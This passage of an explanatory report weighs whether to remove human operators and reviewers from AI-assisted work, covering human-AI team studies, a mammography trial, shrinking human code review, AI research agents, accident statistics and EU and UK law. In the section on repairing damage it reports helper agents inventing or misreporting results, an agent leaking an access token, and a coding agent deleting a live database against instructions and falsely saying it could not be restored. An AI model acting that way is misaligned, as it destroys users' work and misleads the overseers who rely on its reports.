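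The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Two of the tasks came from one set of experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, human-AI pairs outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, a human checker helps most where a company would be least tempted to remove her, and she may start to lower accuracy once the AI is better than she is.

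Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Pairs of a person and an AI did better at creating content than at choosing between options, although their gain over the better partner working alone on creative tasks could have been due to chance. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, too few to show whether that works better.

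*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly tested systems that sort items into categories. Their results also varied enormously. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro's team looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that human-AI pairs were improving.

Newer studies suggest that Vaccaro's findings also hold for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a review that updates itself, using AI agents to find studies, decide which ones qualify and extract their results. Almost none of its studies overlap with Vaccaro's. People again did better with AI than without it, but the pairs again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Pairs that divided the work tended to do better. The agents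 may have misread some studies, but it would be a coincidence if their errors had produced the same pattern Vaccaro found.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a review of 52 health-care studies in which AI generally helped clinicians, but teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than the reviewers expected. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians made better diagnoses with a customised chatbot than with their usual resources. They scored about 10 points higher when they saw the chatbot's opinion first and about 7 points higher when they saw it second. This comparison shows that AI helps doctors, but someone deciding whether to remove the doctor needs to know whether a doctor improves on the AI working alone.

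*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about his team's experiment with 227 radiologists. An AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them on a standard measure. Showing the radiologists the AI's readings did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave those readings too little weight. The readings helped when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, but did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore proposed letting AI read the cases it is confident about, giving the rest to clinicians, and showing them the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

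### One radiologist instead of two

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a more cautious way of dividing the work. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, AI scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

A trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to screening by two radiologists without AI. The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. A screening method that misses more cancers should lead to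 more interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

The trial tested whether the AI arrangement was worse by more than a preset margin and found that it was not. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further, saying that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

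Other results favour the AI arrangement more clearly. epocrates reports that two radiologists without AI caught 73.8% of the cancers, significantly fewer than the AI-supported group. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) describes earlier analyses of the trial, which found that the AI group's radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening detected 29% more cancers. Detection may have risen by more than interval cancers fell because some of the extra cancers were growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years.

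A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves about 1.1, so nearly nine women in ten must have had a single reader. The hospitals lost no measurable accuracy. But a radiologist still read every scan, and the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much that radiologist contributed. It also can't show whether radiologists who read this way for ten years would keep their skill.

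### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers usually submit a change to a company's software as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before it is merged into the main code. When AI writes the changes, there are more of them to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI.

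The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI caused only part of that rise, and the researchers' main estimate is that it increased each developer's output by 46%. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and the company filled the gap with AI reviewers.

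| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that the staff commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no colleague reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer approved twice as many pull requests without commenting, while still writing about three reviews with comments a month. The decline in human review affected all code, since pull requests labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. The labelled ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

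The quality of the code did not obviously suffer. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet, service outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The results therefore do not establish that human reviewers had contributed little. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, where the gains were largest.

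Other studies also find that human review is declining in places, though they disagree on the details. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents merged faster on average than human ones, perhaps because the tasks were smaller. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written jointly by a person and AI closed without an explicit review. Joint pull requests from people with little stake in the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for code written by people alone.

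*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a share that hardly changed over more than two years. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared after the analysts adjusted for who had contributed the code. The share reviewed fell most among "fleet operators", the heaviest users of automation, from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% if the analysts counted only projects active throughout. An organisation's average review rate can therefore stay high while a few heavy users ship most of their code without review.

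### Noticing that the work has gone wrong

A reviewer who reads one change at a time may never ask whether the project as a whole makes sense. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents can judge that for themselves. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

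The agents did the engineering well. They rented and repaired computing equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results, and they needed human help with only one software bug. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the 11 who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' judgment was much worse. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few signals that might reveal when a model's data had changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. The author who reviewed its work called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

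The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. One reviewed drafts over about fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started over, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They already had the criticism they needed, and a human supervisor could have helped by ordering them to drop the approach. But the experiment didn't include a supervisor who checked their work on the second day, so it can't show how much that would have helped.

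Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

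People don't always notice an AI's mistakes either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which management consultants completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when they used AI for work it was good at. On a task just beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those who didn't. The researchers who rejected the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions, which probably made the flaws easier to see. A supervisor who knew the subject less well might have accepted the papers.

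### Repairing the damage

AI systems can catch some of their own errors. In the research experiment, the main agent delegated tasks to helper agents, which invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. But in one run the agent saved an access token, a kind of password, in its code repository, and the researchers found it when they read the logs.

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no more changes. Lemkin noticed the loss himself. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones to remove the opportunity for the error, as Kletz recommended for human slips. The case became famous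 because Lemkin described it in public, so it can't show how often agents do such damage or how often nobody notices.

Code is harder to repair for people who don't know it, and programmers learn their colleagues' code partly by reviewing it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6 at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, while pull requests of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones that AI had introduced. Nearly a third of the company's pull requests now get no human review. If code from one of those fails, the engineer on call may be the first person other than its author to read it.

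## Deciding whether to remove the person, and what would settle it

A software company thinking of dropping human review and an airline thinking of dropping a pilot face the same calculation, which has three terms. *E* is the number of accidents that operators cause, meaning those that would not have happened without their errors. *S* is the number of accidents that operators now prevent and that would happen once they had gone. *N* is the number of accidents that the replacement would add through faults of its own. Removing operators reduces accidents only if

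E > S + N

In a hypothetical system, operators cause 8 accidents per million operations (flights, trips or procedures), and engineers expect the replacement to add 3. Operators intervene 200,000 times per million operations, which matches the 20% of airline flights on which observers saw a malfunction. S then depends on the save fraction, the share of those interventions that prevented an accident.

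| Save fraction | S | N | Accidents after removal (S + N) | Compared with E = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 fewer |
| 2.5 in 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 8 | No change |
| 4 in 100,000 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 more |

The accident files would look the same in all three rows. The first and last rows differ by only six saves in 200,000 interventions, so small counting errors matter.

Accidents are also easy to put in the wrong term. S covers only those that the replacement would fail to prevent. If the replacement prevented half of the eight in the last row, S would fall to 4, and removing the person would then reduce accidents by one per million operations. If some accidents are much worse than others, the analyst should count deaths or serious injuries instead.

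### Which terms anyone has measured

E is the best known of the three, though accident files tend to overstate it by including some accidents that would have happened anyway.

N can't be measured until the replacement is in service. Until then, engineers estimate it from tests, simulations and experience with similar equipment, and these estimates leave out failures that nobody thought of. N should also include errors by people whose jobs the replacement creates or changes. For example, if a human remote assistant wrongly tells a stopped car to proceed and it hits someone, a company that counted only the drivers' errors it had eliminated would miss that accident.

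S is mostly a guess, because nobody has measured the save fraction.

Once a system runs without operators, analysts no longer need to know S separately, because the system's accident record includes both S and N. They can compare that record with those of similar systems that still have operators. Analysts of robotaxi crashes do this without working out how many crashes a human driver would have prevented. But the comparison is possible only after someone has removed the operator, and it works only for accidents frequent enough to compare.

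### Ruling out rare accidents

A system that has an accident once in 500 operations on average still has about a 14% chance of completing 1,000 without one, so a clean record of that length doesn't show that a system is very safe. Statisticians usually ask how high the accident rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of such a record. If each operation has a probability p of an accident, the chance of n clean operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. By this standard, 1,000 clean operations rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000.

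Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out only complication rates above 3%, which is not very reassuring for a complication as serious as a cut bile duct.

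In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no more deadly than that, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

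That figure assumes the cars kill no one. If they killed people 20% less often than human drivers do, the developer would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a 20% reduction in injuries would take only 161 million miles.

Fleets have grown since then. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, a company would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years. The comparisons are rough because the benchmark covers all roads and motor vehicles in the United States, including motorcycles. They still explain why Waymo can show a large fall in injuries but can't yet say how its cars compare on deaths.

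Safety is even harder to demonstrate in flying. Holbrook and colleagues quote a rate of two fatal accidents per 10 million flights. To show that they were no worse, airliners without pilots would have to complete 15 million flights without a fatal accident. A hundred aircraft making five flights a day would take 82 years to do this.

The benchmark would also change in that time. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013, largely because manufacturers built better vehicles. After decades of testing, a developer might prove only that its cars were safer than human drivers had been when the test began.

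Developers start with some knowledge, though. A researcher replying to Kalra and Paddock on an engineers' mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, pointed out that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence in it before its first trip. The researcher's group therefore asks how much accident-free driving should add to that confidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly argues that analysts who use the 95% limit to be on the safe side can make worse decisions, so they should state what they already know and use all of it.

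Suppose the invented system's engineers are 90% sure that the replacement will have 5 accidents per million operations, but see a 10% chance of a serious flaw that would cause 50. It then runs 100,000 times without an accident. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate is probably below 30 per million, nearly four times the 8 that operators cause. But a system with the serious flaw would have had less than a 1% chance of running that many times without an accident, so the engineers can lower their estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to about 0.1%.

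The same clean run is much weaker evidence about a modest defect. If the engineers had thought rates of 5 and 11 per million equally likely, they should still give 11 a 35% chance. The researcher on the mailing list agrees that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. Developers tend to be optimistic about their own products, so a regulator would want someone independent to set the starting estimate.

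### Evidence that would narrow the guesses

The most direct way to learn what operators contribute is to find out what the system would have done without their actions. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers do this with test cars. Whenever the trained driver takes over, engineers reconstruct the event to determine whether the car would have crashed if she hadn't. Counting these crashes gives a combined estimate of S and N, because they include both the hazards the car missed and those it created. This works only if the driver was paying attention, since a near miss that neither she nor the software noticed leaves no takeover to examine.

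A company can also run the software without letting it act while a person does the work, then compare their decisions. This costs little and puts nobody at risk, but the comparison becomes less reliable after the first disagreement. If the software would have braked and the driver didn't, the recording can't show how the car behind would have reacted. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened next, and simulated drivers may behave better than real ones.

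Organisations could also record what operators do right. British and Irish air traffic services already use a survey in which trained observers watch controllers at work and note five kinds of good practice, including active listening and "defensive controlling". Holbrook and colleagues recommend that aviation organisations encourage staff to report such actions and that reporting systems include a way to do so. They also recommend combining these reports with flight-recorder data, since the recorder shows what a pilot did but only the pilot can explain why. Such records would give a better count of interventions, but not of how many prevented an accident.

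Kalra and Paddock doubt that developers can establish that driverless cars are safe before the public uses them, even with better tests. They recommend pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews, and regulations designed from the start to change as results come in. Companies in other fields could likewise remove operators in stages, after setting a rule for when to bring them back.

In the invented system, the first stage might cover 100,000 operations, and the company might agree to restore the operators after a third accident. A replacement with 5 accidents per million operations would lead to their return less than 2% of the time, and one with 50 per million would do so 88% of the time. One with 11 per million, which is worse than the operators, would do so only 10% of the time. A first stage this small would therefore usually detect a much worse replacement but rarely a slightly worse one.

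The company would need about 3.4 million operations to distinguish a rate of 5 from the operators' 8 with reasonable reliability. If the true rate were 11, it would cause about 10 extra accidents over those operations. It could stop sooner by also counting warning signs that are more common than accidents. California's regulator did something similar when it took Waymo's cars off freeways over incidents that hurt nobody.

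A stopping rule also requires operators who can be brought back. An airline that had dismissed half its pilots could not restore two-person crews within a week, and pilots it had moved to other work might have lost some of their skills. The airline would have to keep enough pilots employed and in practice until the trial ended, which would reduce the savings that made removal attractive.

Finally, a trial should count the work that moves to other people, such as firefighters dealing with stopped robotaxis. Their hours don't appear in E, S or N unless someone is hurt, but a city deciding whether to allow the service would want to know about them.

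### Choices short of removal

Companies can also give the operator a smaller or different job, and each of these arrangements has a typical way of failing.

| Arrangement | The operator's job | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The machine blocks certain errors | All the work | On errors that its designers didn't foresee |
| The machine advises | The final decision | When the operator trusts it too much or too little |
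| The machine does the clear cases | The difficult cases | When the machine misjudges which cases are clear |
| The machine does the work, with an operator watching | Noticing trouble and taking over | When her attention wanders |
| The machine does the work and can call remote staff | Answering requests | When many machines call at once |
| The machine takes over in an emergency | All the work until she can't do it | When the machine doesn't detect that she needs help |

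Any of these may do better than both full human control and removal. In the invented system, a device like an interlock might prevent half of the 8 accidents that operators cause and add 1 of its own. If operators still made as many saves as before, 5 accidents per million operations would remain. Removal also leaves 5 in the best row of the first table, but it leaves 11 in the worst. A manager who doesn't know the save fraction would be wise to choose the device, because its result doesn't depend on that number.

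The device's advantage depends on the operators staying as good at intervening as they were before. This is more likely when the machine only blocks errors, since the operators still do all the work and stay in practice, and much less likely when they mostly watch.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for recruitment, credit decisions and medical devices, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely with a button or something similar. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. The European Commission's *Article 14* has the full text of the requirement, including the July 2026 amendments.

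The requirement is strictest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. EU or national law may waive this double check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Lawmakers postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), saying that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In general,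 a system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its maker later changes the design significantly.

The article gives overseers the means to intervene but does not require anyone to show that their interventions help. The bail judges who overruled an algorithm made its results worse on average. The Act mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that people can't always see how a model reached its result and so may judge it badly. A stop button helps only if stopping is safe, which it is for a program that ranks job applicants but may not be for a machine that is keeping a patient alive.

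Britain's Automated Vehicles Act allows vehicles to operate without a driver. Its section *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires ministers to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for road safety in Great Britain to improve.

The second aim roughly requires E to exceed S + N. The first is stricter, because careful and competent drivers cause fewer crashes than drivers in general, some of whom are drunk or half asleep. A car could therefore make the roads safer than they are now without meeting the first aim.

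The Act also requires a vehicle able to drive itself for a whole journey to have a regulated body that keeps it roadworthy and deals with breakdowns, as the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* explains. The government opened a consultation on a draft of the principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in June 2026, and planned to have the detailed regulations in place by the second half of 2027.

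PACTS (2024), a transport safety council that advises Parliament, reports that ministers also intended to include a fairness principle, so that self-driving vehicles don't make things worse for vulnerable road users. If removing drivers cut accidents from 8 to 5 but raised the number that hit pedestrians from 1 to 3, the change would pass the E, S and N test but might fail the fairness principle.

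In June 2026 a United Nations forum took a different approach to the statistical problem when it adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must present a *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, defines this as a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The draft set no single performance threshold. That is sensible because, on Kalra and Paddock's figures, a manufacturer could not prove before sale that it had met a threshold for deaths. But much then depends on how hard the authorities question the safety case.

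### Responsibility and consent

Some people would keep a person in certain jobs whatever the three numbers were, because they think someone should answer for a decision to jail a defendant or refuse a patient treatment. Nobody can punish software or make it feel guilt. People at risk may also have a right to be asked, and pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with driverless cars. A defendant may accept a harsh decision from a judge who listened to him but not from a formula. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes cited by IAPP, suggests that organisations planning oversight look to the EU's data protection law, which already requires human intervention in some automated decisions.

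Supporters of removal can reply that responsibility doesn't have to rest with whoever is at the controls. A court can hold a company liable, and the British Act makes an organisation responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives. A company that keeps an operator who can't see or change what the machine is doing, just so that somebody is there to take the blame, is using that person as a moral crumple zone.

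Those who favor removing the operators can make a similar reply about consent. Pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either. If the first row of the table is right, keeping the operators means three more accidents per million operations, and the people hurt in them will not have consented to the risk.

This reply is strong for cars and aircraft, where nearly everyone mainly wants to arrive alive. It is weaker for courts, because a defendant also wants someone to hear his reasons, and a lower rate of missed court dates doesn't give him that. A society can decide to keep the judge for his sake, but it should then acknowledge the harm her errors cause and make sure she really decides. The same issue arises with hiring software. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance considers how much the system actually influences a decision,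 so an employer can't necessarily escape the high-risk rules by having a person formally make the final choice.
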